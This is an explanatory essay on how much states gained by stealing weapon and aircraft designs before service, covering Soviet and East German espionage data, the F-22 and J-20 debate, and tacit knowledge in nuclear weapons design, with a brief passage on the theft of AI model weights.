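# What Thieves Gained by Stealing Weapon and Aircraft Designs Before They Entered Service

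## What counts as theft before service, and how its gains are measured

Design theft means secretly taking drawings, data or technical descriptions of a system, rather than capturing or buying the system itself. States have stolen one another's weapon and aircraft designs for generations, sometimes years before the owner had a finished product. While American laboratories were still developing the atomic bomb, Soviet spies sent home details of it and early ideas for a hydrogen bomb. Soviet agents collected documents on Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, while a Soviet design bureau worked on a rival, the Tu-144. Israel obtained production plans for the French Mirage fighter. Chinese hackers copied files on two American stealth fighters, the F-22 and the F-35, and Western observers have looked for traces of those files in two Chinese aircraft, the J-20 and the FC-31. Security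 researchers have recently begun to worry about the theft of AI models that a company has trained but not released.

The distinction between design theft and capture or purchase matters because drawings and a working example give a thief different starting points. *Buy, Build, or Steal* (Saunders and Wiseman, 2011), a study of how China acquired military aviation technology, sorts a developing country's options into the three in its title, plus mixtures such as reverse engineering, in which engineers take an example apart to learn how it works. Its "steal" category is broader than design theft because it includes covert purchases of hardware through third countries. It also includes an example that was not design theft. In September 1958 a Taiwanese fighter hit a Chinese MiG-17 with an American Sidewinder missile, which lodged in the fuselage without exploding. The Soviet Union persuaded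 China to hand the missile over and copied it as the K-13. The Soviet engineers had no drawings and worked from the missile itself, whereas the thieves in most of the cases that follow had only papers or files.

### The stages of a programme

A weapon or aircraft programme moves roughly from an idea to a workable design, then to a prototype, production and service. The Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* sets out the US Department of Defense's formal version of this sequence, which has three decision points called Milestones A, B and C. According to the Congressional Research Service, Milestone A starts work on maturing the technology, Milestone B starts engineering and manufacturing development, and Milestone C starts production.

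The American system also prescribes which design documents should exist at each point. Together they form a technical data package, which the Defense Acquisition University's *What is a Technical Data Package (TDP)?* defines as a technical description adequate to support an item's production, engineering and logistics, among other things. The package comes in three levels of detail. *MIL-STD-31000 Technical Data Packages in Acquisition* (Windham, 2024), a set of US Army slides, matches each level to the milestones, which gives a fair guide to what a thief could find in the files.

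**Idea.** In this opening phase, analysts settle on a viable concept and turn a gap in the forces' abilities into requirements for a system, according to *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109*. The documents are conceptual, consisting of simple sketches or models, artists' renderings and basic text. A thief can learn from them what the owner wants and what its scientists think possible. But nobody could build anything from these documents, and the concept may not work.

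In the workable design stage, engineers do research, compare alternatives and draw up preliminary designs. A thief can take calculations, test results, records of failed approaches and the reasons for choosing one approach over another. Engineers also build some prototypes in this stage, so it overlaps with the next.

**Prototype and development.** After Milestone B, the owner builds and tests the item itself. The developmental-level package supports analysis of one specific design, the making of prototypes and limited production "by, or with assistance from, the original design activity". Its intended users can therefore consult the people who designed the item, but a thief cannot. The drawings may also contain faults that testing has not yet exposed.

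**Production.** The product-level package should define the item well enough for a competent manufacturer to make it. It can include drawings, specifications, software documentation, quality checks and the designs of special tools and inspection equipment. Windham insists that the package is an engineering document meant to define the item. It largely leaves the manufacturer to decide how to make the item, except where a particular technique is critical to performance. A thief who also wants the factory's methods will often have to steal other documents.

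A system enters service when the owner's forces or customers begin using it regularly. Many people then have records of how it performs and its operating and maintenance manuals, which American rules exclude from the technical data package. The system also becomes easier to buy, photograph or capture.

These are modern American rules, which neither the wartime bomb project nor a French aircraft factory of the 1960s followed. Saunders and Wiseman also describe the access that espionage provides as haphazard and potentially incomplete. The levels still help in reading the cases, because "they stole the plans" can refer to a sketch of a concept or to a full set of production drawings.

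The period before service can be very long. The Advanced Tactical Fighter programme, which produced the F-22, entered its demonstration phase in 1986, according to the U.S. Air Force's *F-22 Raptor* (2026). Two competing prototypes first flew in late 1990, full development of the winner began in 1991, and the first development aircraft flew in 1997. Limited production was approved in 2001 and full production in 2005. The U.S. Air Force's *F-22 Raptor Fact Sheet* dates initial operating capability, the usual American marker of entry into service, to December 2005, about fifteen years after the first prototype flight and nineteen after the demonstration phase began. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), an annual review by the audit office of the US Congress, reports that major American programmes take an average of over 12 years to deliver a capability. Throughout that time, design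 documents accumulate on the computers of both contractors and governments.

### Where the cases fall

The table sorts the cases by the stage the owner had reached when the thief took much of the material. Thefts often ran for years, so assigning each case a single stage is a simplification.

| System and owner | Thief | Owner's stage | Before service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb (United States) | Soviet Union | Idea, with no workable design | Yes |
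| Atomic bomb (United States, with British help) | Soviet Union | Development | Yes |
| Concorde (Britain and France) | Soviet Union | Development | Yes |
| F-35 (United States) | China | Development | Yes |
| Mirage III (France) | Israel | Service | Borderline |
| F-22 (United States) | China | Service | Borderline |

The Potsdam conference of July 1945 has no row of its own because it is part of the atomic bomb case. At the conference, President Truman hinted to Stalin at a new weapon that Stalin already knew about from his spies, and the question is what Stalin gained by knowing beforehand.

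Strictly, the Mirage III and the F-22 do not belong in the table, since both were already in service when thieves took much of the material. The Mirage is still useful because it is the clearest example of what a thief can do with complete production plans, which exist only late in a programme. The F-22 is useful because the United States refused to export it, so Chinese engineers could not buy one and take it apart. They had files but no aircraft, much like someone who has stolen the design of an unfinished fighter.

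The gains in both cases should be discounted when they are used as precedents for earlier theft. By the time an aircraft is in service, its owner has found and corrected many of the design's faults, but a thief who takes the drawings ten years earlier gets those faults too.

### Three measures of the gain

Time saved is how much earlier the thief had a working system than it would have had without the theft. Exploitation lag is the time from the thief's receipt of the material to its first working product that draws on that material. Discovery lag is the time from the first known loss to when the victim learns of it.

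An invented example shows how they differ. Country A starts work on an air-to-air missile in 2001 and brings it into service in 2010. In March 2004 an engineer in A photographs the drawings of the seeker, the part that finds the target, and the film reaches country B that June. In June 2011 B test-fires its first working missile with a seeker copied from the drawings. A's security service learns of the loss in March 2012.

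Once the dates are known, both lags can be calculated without guesswork. The exploitation lag is seven years, from June 2004 to June 2011. The discovery lag is eight years, from March 2004 to March 2012, so A discovered the theft nine months after B's missile worked.

The time saved depends on when B would have fielded a missile without the theft. Suppose that before the theft B's defence ministry had planned a missile of its own for June 2014. If B would have met that date, the theft saved three years. But if B's missile programmes usually finish two years late, the realistic date was June 2016 and the theft saved five years. If B had a second design team that was disbanded when the film arrived but would have succeeded by June 2012, the theft saved one year. And if the stolen seeker suited B's factories badly, and B's own approach would have worked by June 2010, the theft delayed B by a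 year. The exploitation lag is seven years in all four cases.

Time saved cannot be measured directly, because it depends on when B would have finished the missile without the theft. No archive can record that date, though one may hold the ministry's plan or an engineer's opinion of how long the work would have taken.

Thieves sometimes record estimates of what they gained, and some Soviet estimates reached the West during the Cold War. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) drew on the Soviet Union's own assessments of how Western documents and equipment had contributed to its military research. Soviet officials credited documents on the American F-18 fighter's fire-control radar with saving about five years of development. The paper estimated that Western material shortened Soviet projects by up to two years if they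 were already well advanced and by up to five if they were at an earlier stage. These stages are those of the thief's project, which may differ from the owner's.

These are better than an outsider's guess, but they are still estimates by people with an interest in the answer. The Pentagon paper warned that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings to enhance their own role, although it judged the reported savings conservative overall. It also said that the basic time for fielding advanced Soviet weapons had stayed "about the same". The savings and the unchanged fielding time can both be real if designers used the years they saved to build a more sophisticated weapon instead of an earlier one. A claim about time saved therefore has to specify how capable the system is, because the time saved in building any working radar may be quite different from the time saved in building one equally advanced.

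The two lags also have weaknesses. The discovery lag grows if a loss earlier than the first known one comes to light. The exploitation lag depends on showing that a product draws on the stolen material, which is hard when two teams working on the same problem could have reached similar shapes independently. A new document can settle such disputes, but it can only narrow the range for time saved.

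Comparing finished copies would also miss some gains. The F-18 papers helped Soviet engineers build their own radar and also specify countermeasures against the American aircraft's radar. For the exploitation lag, a jammer designed from stolen drawings counts as a working product, but a decision to start or abandon a programme does not, so a historian has to describe the decision's value in other terms.

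### What the thief must already have

Two terms describe what a thief needs, besides the design itself, to make use of it. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and that documents do not fully record, such as a welder's feel for a difficult alloy. Absorptive capacity is the trained people, factories and related experience needed to turn stolen material into a product. Saunders and Wiseman use neither term in setting out their model, but they similarly distinguish industrial capacity, the ability to make and assemble every component, from knowledge, which includes the skill of making many complex systems work together. The American definition of a product-level package presupposes much of this ability when it refers to a "competent manufacturer". How far a lack of such competence limits what a thief can gain is disputed.

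### Model weights and unreleased models

Model weights are the numbers, set by training, that together with the model's code make an AI model work. RAND (2024) studied how to protect weights and noted that a thief who stole them would still need computing power and the model's architecture, its structure before training, to run the model. The architecture is hard to keep secret, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

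An unreleased model is a trained AI model that its developer holds or uses internally but does not offer to the public. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading companies typically use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before any public release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. Even then, only a small set of cybersecurity partners received access, so the model was still unreleased by the definition used here. Release is only a loose counterpart to a weapon's entry into service, because the developer may already have been using the model for some time.

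People can use a model without having its weights. In April 2026, Euronews (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that members of a private online forum had reached Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's outside vendors and had been using it regularly. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. People with this kind of access have no copy of the model, so they can query it only until the company cuts them off. They could still collect its answers and use them to train another model, which is called distillation and doesn't require the weights.

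According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so there was no public case from which to measure an exploitation lag or a discovery lag. RAND, citing models from Meta and the French company Mistral, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, but these leaks were not necessarily thefts.

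## The view that stolen designs close the gap

New weapons are expensive partly because their makers have to find out what doesn't work. Engineers try materials that crack and circuits that overheat, and the finished drawings record the choices that worked. People who think thieves gain a lot from stolen designs argue that the thief gets those choices without funding the failures. In the invented missile example, country B's engineers would learn from the stolen drawings which detector material country A chose for its seeker. They could drop the other candidates and spend the research money elsewhere. The factory could also order machine tools while the engineers were still adapting the design.

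A thief may also get records of failures. Lewis (2014), an analyst at a Washington think tank, told a US congressional commission in *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* that hackers had given China access to defence-industry databases. The databases record design changes, test results and how manufacturers overcame production problems. Lewis thought these records had become more valuable because education and joint production had trained Chinese engineers to understand them. He judged that China would probably have needed years longer to produce a stealth fighter without espionage. On this account, stolen files speed up the work of a thief who already has money, factories and trained people.

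Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, made a similar argument in June 2013, when senators asked whether cyber theft had left the F-35 vulnerable to attack. Kendall was more worried about rivals' own aircraft. In remarks carried by GMA Network, he said the effect of the theft is to "reduce the costs and lead time of our adversaries to doing their own designs". According to Hürriyet Daily News' *F-35 data theft helps US adversaries*, Kendall was reasonably confident that classified information was safe but not at all confident about unclassified information.

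The hearing record, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2014* (2013), gives an idea of how much work a rival might hope to skip. The United States had by then spent $44 billion on developing the F-35. After a cost breach in 2010, the Pentagon had added two years and $4.6 billion to development and testing. But Kendall was also defending a request for another $8.3 billion, and it suited the Pentagon to describe the harm as time saved by rivals rather than as a weakness in the aircraft. His argument may still be right, but it was a general judgement, and testing it takes evidence from many programmes.

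### The advantage of backwardness

Economists have long made a broader version of this argument about whole countries. In 1952 Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian who studied how continental Europe and Russia industrialised after Britain, argued that latecomers could borrow technology the leaders had already developed. The further behind a country was, the more it could borrow and the faster it could grow. This became known as the advantage of backwardness. It doesn't depend on theft, since a latecomer can also buy machines or hire foreign engineers.

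Scholars of international relations applied the idea to weapons. They argue that a rising state can close the military gap with the most advanced countries relatively easily and quickly by free-riding on their research. Gilli and Gilli (2018) describe this reasoning in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* but reject its conclusion. More recent work adds that globalisation, better communications and components with both civilian and military uses have made catching up even easier. Gilli and Gilli object that these claims lack empirical support. Two bodies of evidence do cover large numbers of thefts, one from the Soviet Union and the other from East Germany.

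### What Soviet ministries reported

The Office of the Secretary of Defense's 1985 paper describes how the Soviet Union's Military Industrial Commission (VPK) organised the collection of Western technology. Weapons designers in 12 industries requested particular documents or equipment. The VPK compiled their requests into lists, attached budgets and assigned them to the KGB, the military intelligence service (GRU) and other collectors. The ministries later evaluated what they received, and the VPK compiled an annual report for the country's leaders with totals for items obtained and roubles saved.

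According to these accounts, Western material helped over 4,000 Soviet military research projects a year in the late 1970s and over 5,000 a year in the early 1980s. The paper divides the benefits into four kinds.

| Effect of Western material | Projects a year |
|---|---|
| Raised the project's technical level | Several thousand |
| Shortened or eliminated a phase of research | More than a thousand |
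| Started a new project | Several hundred |
| Redirected the technical approach | About a hundred |

Most of the projects therefore got a better product rather than an earlier one, which fits the unchanged fielding time. The reported savings of up to five years apply to a minority of projects and only to research time, which is just part of the time needed to put a weapon into service.

The ministries also reported saving about 1.4 billion roubles in research costs between 1976 and 1980. The two responsible for aviation and for armour and optical equipment accounted for almost half a billion of that, which the paper equates to $800 million of research and over 100,000 person-years. The documents on the F-18's radar alone saved an estimated $55 million. These figures cover mainly salaries, bonuses and, in some cases, cancelled tests. They leave out capital costs, and the ministries counted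 a saving only in the year of acquisition, even if it lasted longer.

The Soviet figures do not show that stealing was cheaper overall than doing the research, although individual thefts plainly were. In the late 1970s the VPK reserved about half a billion roubles a year to buy Western documents and single pieces of equipment. If the fund stayed that size for all five years, it totalled 2.5 billion roubles, well above the reported savings. The comparison is rough, because collectors may not have spent the whole fund and the savings omit any gain in a weapon's performance.

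The figures also cover much more than design theft. About 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 documents that Soviet collectors acquired each year were unclassified material such as conference papers and NASA reports. Many of the requests were for equipment. Secret collection mattered more for the best material. The Soviet and East European intelligence services were involved in about 90 percent of the acquisitions that Soviet officials judged most significant, but those acquisitions made up only 5 to 10 percent of the requests that collectors fully satisfied.

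Like Soviet managers, the Pentagon had a reason to favour large numbers, since it published the figures to persuade Western countries to guard their technology better. The paper does not name the organisation that prepared it, but Gates, then the CIA's head of analysis, hinted in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* that it was his agency, telling the recipient that the "graphics and style" might look familiar. If the CIA did prepare the paper, it was unlikely to lose influence by reporting a large foreign threat.

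The designers' behaviour is perhaps better evidence than their estimates. The number of VPK requests grew by about 15 percent a year, which suggests that designers found the material useful. This growth is not conclusive evidence, because a central fund paid for the collection, so designers had little reason not to ask.

### What the East German files show

Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, estimated the gains without relying on the thieves' opinions. They used a database kept by the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, that survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. It lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that informants in the West supplied between 1968 and 1989, with the arrival date, source and content keywords for each. The economists used the keywords to sort the material into 16 industrial sectors, such as chemicals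 and machine building. A working paper of the same title, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), describes the data and method in detail.

They then compared each sector's productivity in East and West Germany. Their measure was total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. In simplified form, their main equation is:

change in gap = ρ × stolen items + η × patent difference − θ × current gap + sector effect + year effect + error

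The gap is the logarithm of West German productivity divided by East German productivity, and the outcome is its change over the next three years. "Stolen items" means the number received in the previous three years per million euros of the East German sector's output. The patent difference stands in for the two countries' own research. The sector effect removes any lasting difference in how fast a sector grew in the two countries, and the year effect removes changes common to all sectors. The equation therefore tests whether an East German sector gained on its Western counterpart after spies delivered unusually large amounts of material about it.

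The 2017 estimate of ρ was negative (−0.049), which means that the gap shrank. An increase of one standard deviation in stolen material, about 1.4 items per million euros of output, narrowed the gap by 6.9 percentage points over three years.

This correlation could overstate the effect of espionage, because the Stasi might have concentrated on sectors that planners already expected to catch up. So Glitz and Meyersson repeated the calculation using only variation that the Stasi's later priorities should not have influenced. One version predicted each sector's inflow from the informants already active in 1970. Another used the departure of productive informants, many of whom had probably retired or lost their jobs. Both versions gave larger effects than the main estimate, though the differences were not statistically significant. Glitz and Meyersson also looked for the same pattern between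 West Germany and 18 other countries that did not receive the Stasi's material, and found no general effect.

The size of the total gain is less certain. The estimate published in 2020 is that, without espionage, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. The corresponding 2017 figure works out to about 6 percent. The direction of the effect stayed the same under many changes of method, but its estimated size more than doubled between versions of the same study.

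Either figure is small compared with the gap itself. By the 2017 estimates, West German industry was about 3.1 times as productive as East German industry in 1972 and 2.9 times as productive in 1989. In office machines, computers and electronics, the subject of about two thirds of the sorted items, the gap grew from 4.8 times to 5.2 times, and without espionage it would have reached an estimated 6.6 times.

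The gains also came from a small part of the stolen material. Evaluators rated only 2.8 percent of the graded items "very valuable", and these had by far the largest effect per item. Items rated "valuable" or average had no detectable effect. But low-rated items did seem to help, so the grades were an imperfect guide to usefulness. Still, the pattern resembles the Soviet one, in which officials considered only a small share of what they received highly significant.

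The results support the advantage of backwardness only in part. Sectors that were further behind tended to catch up faster, as Gerschenkron's argument predicts, but espionage helped most where East Germany was already close. The estimated effect was −0.388 in the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps. In the quarter with the largest gaps it was −0.032, which could not be distinguished from zero. The economists attribute this difference to absorptive capacity, meaning that engineers who were nearly level with their Western counterparts could put the information to use.

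### The effect on the thief's own research

Stolen material also reduced East Germany's own patenting. Sectors that received more of it later filed fewer patent applications, while West German patenting did not change. People who favour the theft argument can count this as a success, since saving research money is one of the gains they expect. But the saving does harm if the engineers who would have done the research never learn how to do it. Glitz and Meyersson allowed for the lost patenting by assuming that East Germany would have patented more without espionage, which reduced their estimate of the total gain but did not eliminate it.

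That calculation covers the years up to 1989, so it cannot measure what a country loses over a longer period by letting its competitors choose its research problems. Lewis raised the same concern about China, suggesting that espionage might somewhat slow a country's own development by discouraging original work. Meyersson has described industrial espionage as a way to keep up, and said in an interview quoted by OODA Loop that "it's not a strategy to become a world leader."

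### From factories to frontier weapons

The East German study contains no estimate for fighters or missiles, because keywords for military and aerospace subjects fell outside its 16 sectors. Its finding about sectors close to the West German level does not mean that espionage worked best in advanced technology, since East German productivity compared best in industries such as food and tobacco, petroleum and utilities. A factory in one of these industries can benefit from a stolen process straight away, even if the West German factory remains better, but a fighter that remains worse than its opponent may be shot down.

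The study weakens one objection to the view, which is that spies always inflate their own value. A former head of the Stasi's technology branch put the annual benefit at more than 1.5 billion East German marks in the late 1980s. Glitz and Meyersson calculated about 7.3 billion West German marks for 1988, several times as much. Their figure gives no reason to think that the Stasi exaggerated, but it does not prove that the Stasi understated the benefit, because it depends on the same model that produced such different totals in 2017 and 2020.

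For weapons, the best evidence across many programmes is still the Soviet ministries' reports, which show frequent technical improvements and some large savings of research time. It is less clear whether such savings continue as a country catches up. Saunders and Wiseman argue that advanced technology becomes harder and more expensive to master near the frontier, but they expected China to rely more on espionage as its aircraft industry advanced, because foreign suppliers would not sell it the most sensitive military technology. A state may thus steal more as it catches up, even if each theft saves it less time, because it has fewer other ways to get the technology.

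## The view that drawings do not carry the ability to build

East Germany gained most from espionage in industries where it had already nearly caught up. Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two researchers on military technology, similarly argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that a state can copy the most advanced weapons only if its own industry is close to the level of the state it copies from. They think this limit has tightened greatly over the past 150 years.

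Mauro Gilli told Gady, who interviewed both researchers for The Diplomat, that it is much better to have foreign designs than not to have them. The journal's summary of the article states that imitation "no longer saves time or money", but the article itself claims only that the savings have become small.

### Why complexity favours the original builder

A copier has an advantage over an inventor only if it can acquire the necessary skills and equipment fairly easily and the inventor's know-how reaches it before the weapon is obsolete. Gilli and Gilli argue that both conditions held around 1900 and that growing complexity has since undermined them.

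Gilli and Gilli report that a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each new part can interfere with existing ones. For example, a perfectly made component may corrode because of an electrochemical reaction with its neighbour. A set of n parts has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 300 parts make 44,850 pairs and 300,000 make about 45 billion. Most of those pairs never affect each other, but this calculation, which is not Gilli and Gilli's, illustrates why the number of possible faults can grow much faster than the number of parts.

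Small errors also do more damage than they once did. Three screws that stick out from a stealth aircraft's skin by less than an eighth of an inch can make the aircraft visible to radar. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of software, while the F-22 has 1.7 million, and a minor mistake in that code could ground the aircraft or kill the pilot. A drawing can specify how flush a screw must be, but the factory needs workers and tools that can meet that specification on every aircraft.

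The idea that a copier needs such resources beforehand comes from research on companies. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. Part of their evidence came from psychology, including an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never programmed.

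Companies build this knowledge by doing their own research and running their own factories. Cohen and Levinthal therefore warned that a firm which neglects a field early on may be unable to enter it later. A state that lets stolen results replace some of its own research, as East Germany did, runs a similar risk. Even brilliant analysts in the intelligence service would not solve the problem, because they have to pass the information to the people who use it, and those people need enough background to follow it.

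Gilli and Gilli add that the capacity needed for weapons has become highly specific. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business, because making cars required much the same tools and skills. Stealth coatings have no comparable civilian use. Their clearest example from espionage is the quiet propeller that the US Navy developed for its submarines. The Walker spy ring helped the Soviet Union learn how to manufacture the propeller, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make it.

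Even legal access to a design may not be enough. Japan had a leading high-technology industry and decades of experience building weapons with the United States when it developed the F-2 fighter from the American F-16. One scholar quoted by Gilli and Gilli judged the F-2 no better than the F-16C and at least twice as expensive to produce.

### Knowledge that stays with the builders

A thief with the right factories would still lack the knowledge that the original builders never wrote down. Designers settle many questions by trial and error, and an experienced engineer may know that one part will be easier to make than another without being able to explain why. Mauro Gilli told Gady that stolen designs may also be out of date or omit the procedures for making certain materials.

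Much of this knowledge belongs to teams, so no defector could bring all of it. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first American stealth fighter, and more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. The Lockheed designer Clarence "Kelly" Johnson thought the F-117 would never fly because its shape was so inefficient. It could not have flown without flight-control software, which drew on more than twenty years of work by dozens of other people.

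Gilli and Gilli point out that even the original maker can lose the knowledge needed for production. The United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to reproduce Fogbank, a material for nuclear warheads that it had made in the 1980s. Nearly all the staff with production experience had left. But few records of the process remained either, so the episode cannot show how much good records would have helped.

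They also cite a 2017 study that put the cost of restarting F-22 production, which had ended six years earlier, at $10 billion, even though the United States had designed the aircraft and owned every drawing. A restart would presumably require new tools and suppliers as well as retrained workers, so this figure does not measure lost skill alone. But it does suggest that a country with a complete set of drawings still needs much more before it can build the aircraft.

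### The Dreadnought and the F-22

Gilli and Gilli test their argument by comparing two rising powers that tried to match the best weapon of their time. One was Germany, which tried to match HMS Dreadnought. This British battleship, commissioned in 1906, had the firepower of two or three earlier battleships and made them obsolete. They intend the German case to show that a country could once catch up quickly despite serious handicaps.

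Germany had only just over a decade of experience building warships. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the navy, feared that costlier ships would lose him political support and obstructed research on turbines. The navy had known since 1903 that a battleship armed entirely with big guns was coming, but its yards kept working on obsolete designs until late 1905. Germany still matched the Dreadnought within three to five years by drawing on its civilian industries, including Krupp's expertise in steel and a chemical industry that made better propellants. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets, according to Gilli and Gilli.

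Gilli and Gilli use China's case to argue that a modern country can have far more help than an earlier imitator and still do worse. Western aerospace companies had set up joint ventures in China, and Russian experts had trained Chinese workers to assemble fighters. Gilli and Gilli also report that Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and accessed about fifty terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China's stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, twelve years after the F-22, and they judged it clearly inferior to the American plane.

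The J-20's general shape resembled the F-22's, though it had small forward wings that made it easier to detect from the front. The engines were much further behind. China spent about $22 billion developing combat aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015, but the J-20 flew with Russian engines or older Chinese ones, and the engine intended for it exploded in a ground test in 2015. Chinese media also reported problems with the flight-control software.

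If globalisation and hacking had made copying easier, China should have caught up more easily than Germany did. The comparison is good evidence that catching up has become harder, but weaker evidence about theft, because Germany made little use of the British information it had. Germany's success shows that an industrial country could build a modern battleship in 1910 with or without stolen information.

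The Chinese case has a different weakness, which is that it wrongly measures time saved against the F-22's timetable. Gilli and Gilli conclude that imitation saved China little time, since the J-20 took about twenty years from launch to service, roughly as long as the F-22. But in the late 1990s China's experience of producing combat aircraft was limited to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s, so matching the American timetable from such a low starting point could reflect a large saving.

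The cost comparison has similar problems. Gilli and Gilli cite an estimate of $100 million to $120 million for each J-20, against $143 million for an F-22. They put China's advantage at 14 to 20 percent, but those prices imply 16 to 30 percent. The prices are also per aircraft, but stolen designs would mainly reduce development costs. Their account ends in early 2019, when the J-20 had been in service for less than two years, which was too early to tell lasting weaknesses from temporary ones.

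### Reinventing the bomb

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, asked in a 1995 paper whether the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons by ceasing to design and make them for a couple of generations. (MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* includes a version of the paper.) The diagrams and textbooks would survive, but if design also depends on tacit knowledge, later builders would have to reinvent part of that knowledge. The same would be true of a thief who had only the documents.

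"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of American nuclear weapons laboratories, including designers and computing specialists. The laboratories used simulation programs of up to a million lines, but designers said these were only approximations and they relied on judgement to decide when to trust them. A newcomer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to put the knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up.

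Production also required judgement. Parts often picked up small nicks and scratches, and no set of drawings could cover every case in advance, so the factories asked designers whether the damage was important. In the late 1980s the Livermore laboratory handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system.

Some of these people had a reason to stress their own judgement, because they opposed a ban on nuclear testing and argued that written knowledge could not replace tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged this, but noted that laboratory staff who favoured a ban also accepted the role of tacit knowledge. The computing specialists accepted it too, although they might have preferred to defend their programs.

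The sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi then studied countries that had tried to copy an existing bomb. If tacit knowledge mattered, copying should be nearly as hard as inventing, and the copy might differ from the original even if the builders wanted it to be identical. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article about their research, they report that the Soviet copy took four years, slightly longer than the original had taken. American officials said that China had given Pakistan a detailed design, but Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master it.

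Britain had an advantage over the Soviet Union because more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb. They helped to write a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the laboratory's work. They first planned an establishment of fewer than 400 people, which would also develop reactors. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. Britain's bomb took five years and differed from the American design, partly for safety reasons.

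This history supports the claim that much of the work remains after a country obtains the documents, but the dates do not measure how much. Every country also had to produce the nuclear material, which could take years however good its design was. If tacit knowledge alone had determined the pace, Britain, which had people who had worked on the original, would have finished sooner than the Soviet Union, which had no such people. Britain took longer, probably because Stalin gave the project far greater priority. The first tests of all the foreign programmes also appear to have succeeded, which MacKenzie and Spinardi counted as evidence against the strongest version of their own view.

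Their evidence also suggests that the barrier is lower once a country has built up a laboratory. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than it had. The sociologists inferred that tacit knowledge mattered most for a country's first bomb, although these countries also benefited from knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible.

### Objections to the argument

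Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, had warned that closer links with civilian industry could make military technology "lootable", and Gilli and Gilli named him among the scholars they disagreed with. In *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019), Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to Gilli and Gilli's article, and Gilli and Gilli replied. The exchange appeared in *International Security*, which had also published the article.

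Gilli and Gilli also disagreed with Professor Robert Farley about what counts as catching up. Farley objected that China might be behind the United States in stealth but was ahead of everyone else. Gilli and Gilli answered in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that stealth had spread remarkably slowly. A Soviet physicist had published the theory of reducing radar reflections in 1962, and the F-117 had entered service in the 1980s, yet no other country had an aircraft equal to the F-22. They added that second place may be worth little in combat, since a small defect can reveal an aircraft to enemy radar. That may be true, but it does not settle how much theft contributed, because a country could gain many years from stolen designs and still come second.

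Mauro Gilli said the most common objection came from political scientists who believed that a sufficiently determined state would find a way. But even a state that can fund more attempts must give its engineers time to learn from them. Gilli told Gady that China had been working on fighter engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, yet its most advanced ones still exploded in tests.

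China's wider record fits this view less well. *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), a study by the American research organisation MITRE, attributes most of China's current military capabilities to its strategy of absorbing foreign technology, but lists the difficulty of copying advanced technology among the strategy's limits. Both findings can be true if copying works well for most equipment but badly for the few most advanced systems.

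Analysts also disagree about which ability China lacked. Lewis said in 2014 that its manufacturing was no longer an obstacle to producing modern weapons but that its applied research was still too weak in most areas. If so, stolen designs would supply much of what was missing. Gilli and Gilli see manufacturing as part of the problem, because ordinary factories cannot reach the precision that a stealth fighter or its engine requires. China's long trouble with engines supports their view, though engines may be an unusually hard case.

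### Predictions for the cases

The argument makes several predictions that other thefts can test.

| Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Thieves gain most when they can already build something similar | A country with little experience quickly builds a complex system from stolen drawings |
| A copy matches the original's outer shape before its engines, software and reliability | The engines and software catch up as early as the airframe |
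| Thieves do better if they also have help from people who built the original | Documents alone work just as well |
| Exploitation lags are longer for more complex systems | Complex systems take no longer to copy than simple ones |
| Even an intended copy differs from the original | A thief reproduces a complex system exactly from documents |

Even a deliberate resemblance between two aircraft is weak evidence of theft, because anyone with a camera can record an aircraft's outline once it appears in public. Poor engines are weak evidence too, since a country that had stolen nothing might also have them. A thief who had complete engine drawings and still could not make the engine work would be stronger evidence that drawings do not carry the ability to build.

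A country that could have finished its own design in two years can save at most two years by stealing one, however skilled its engineers are. A country that is decades behind could save more time but may be unable to use the drawings. Countries that can manufacture a system but would need many years to design it should therefore save the most time.

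## The view that the main gain is warning and direction, not a copy

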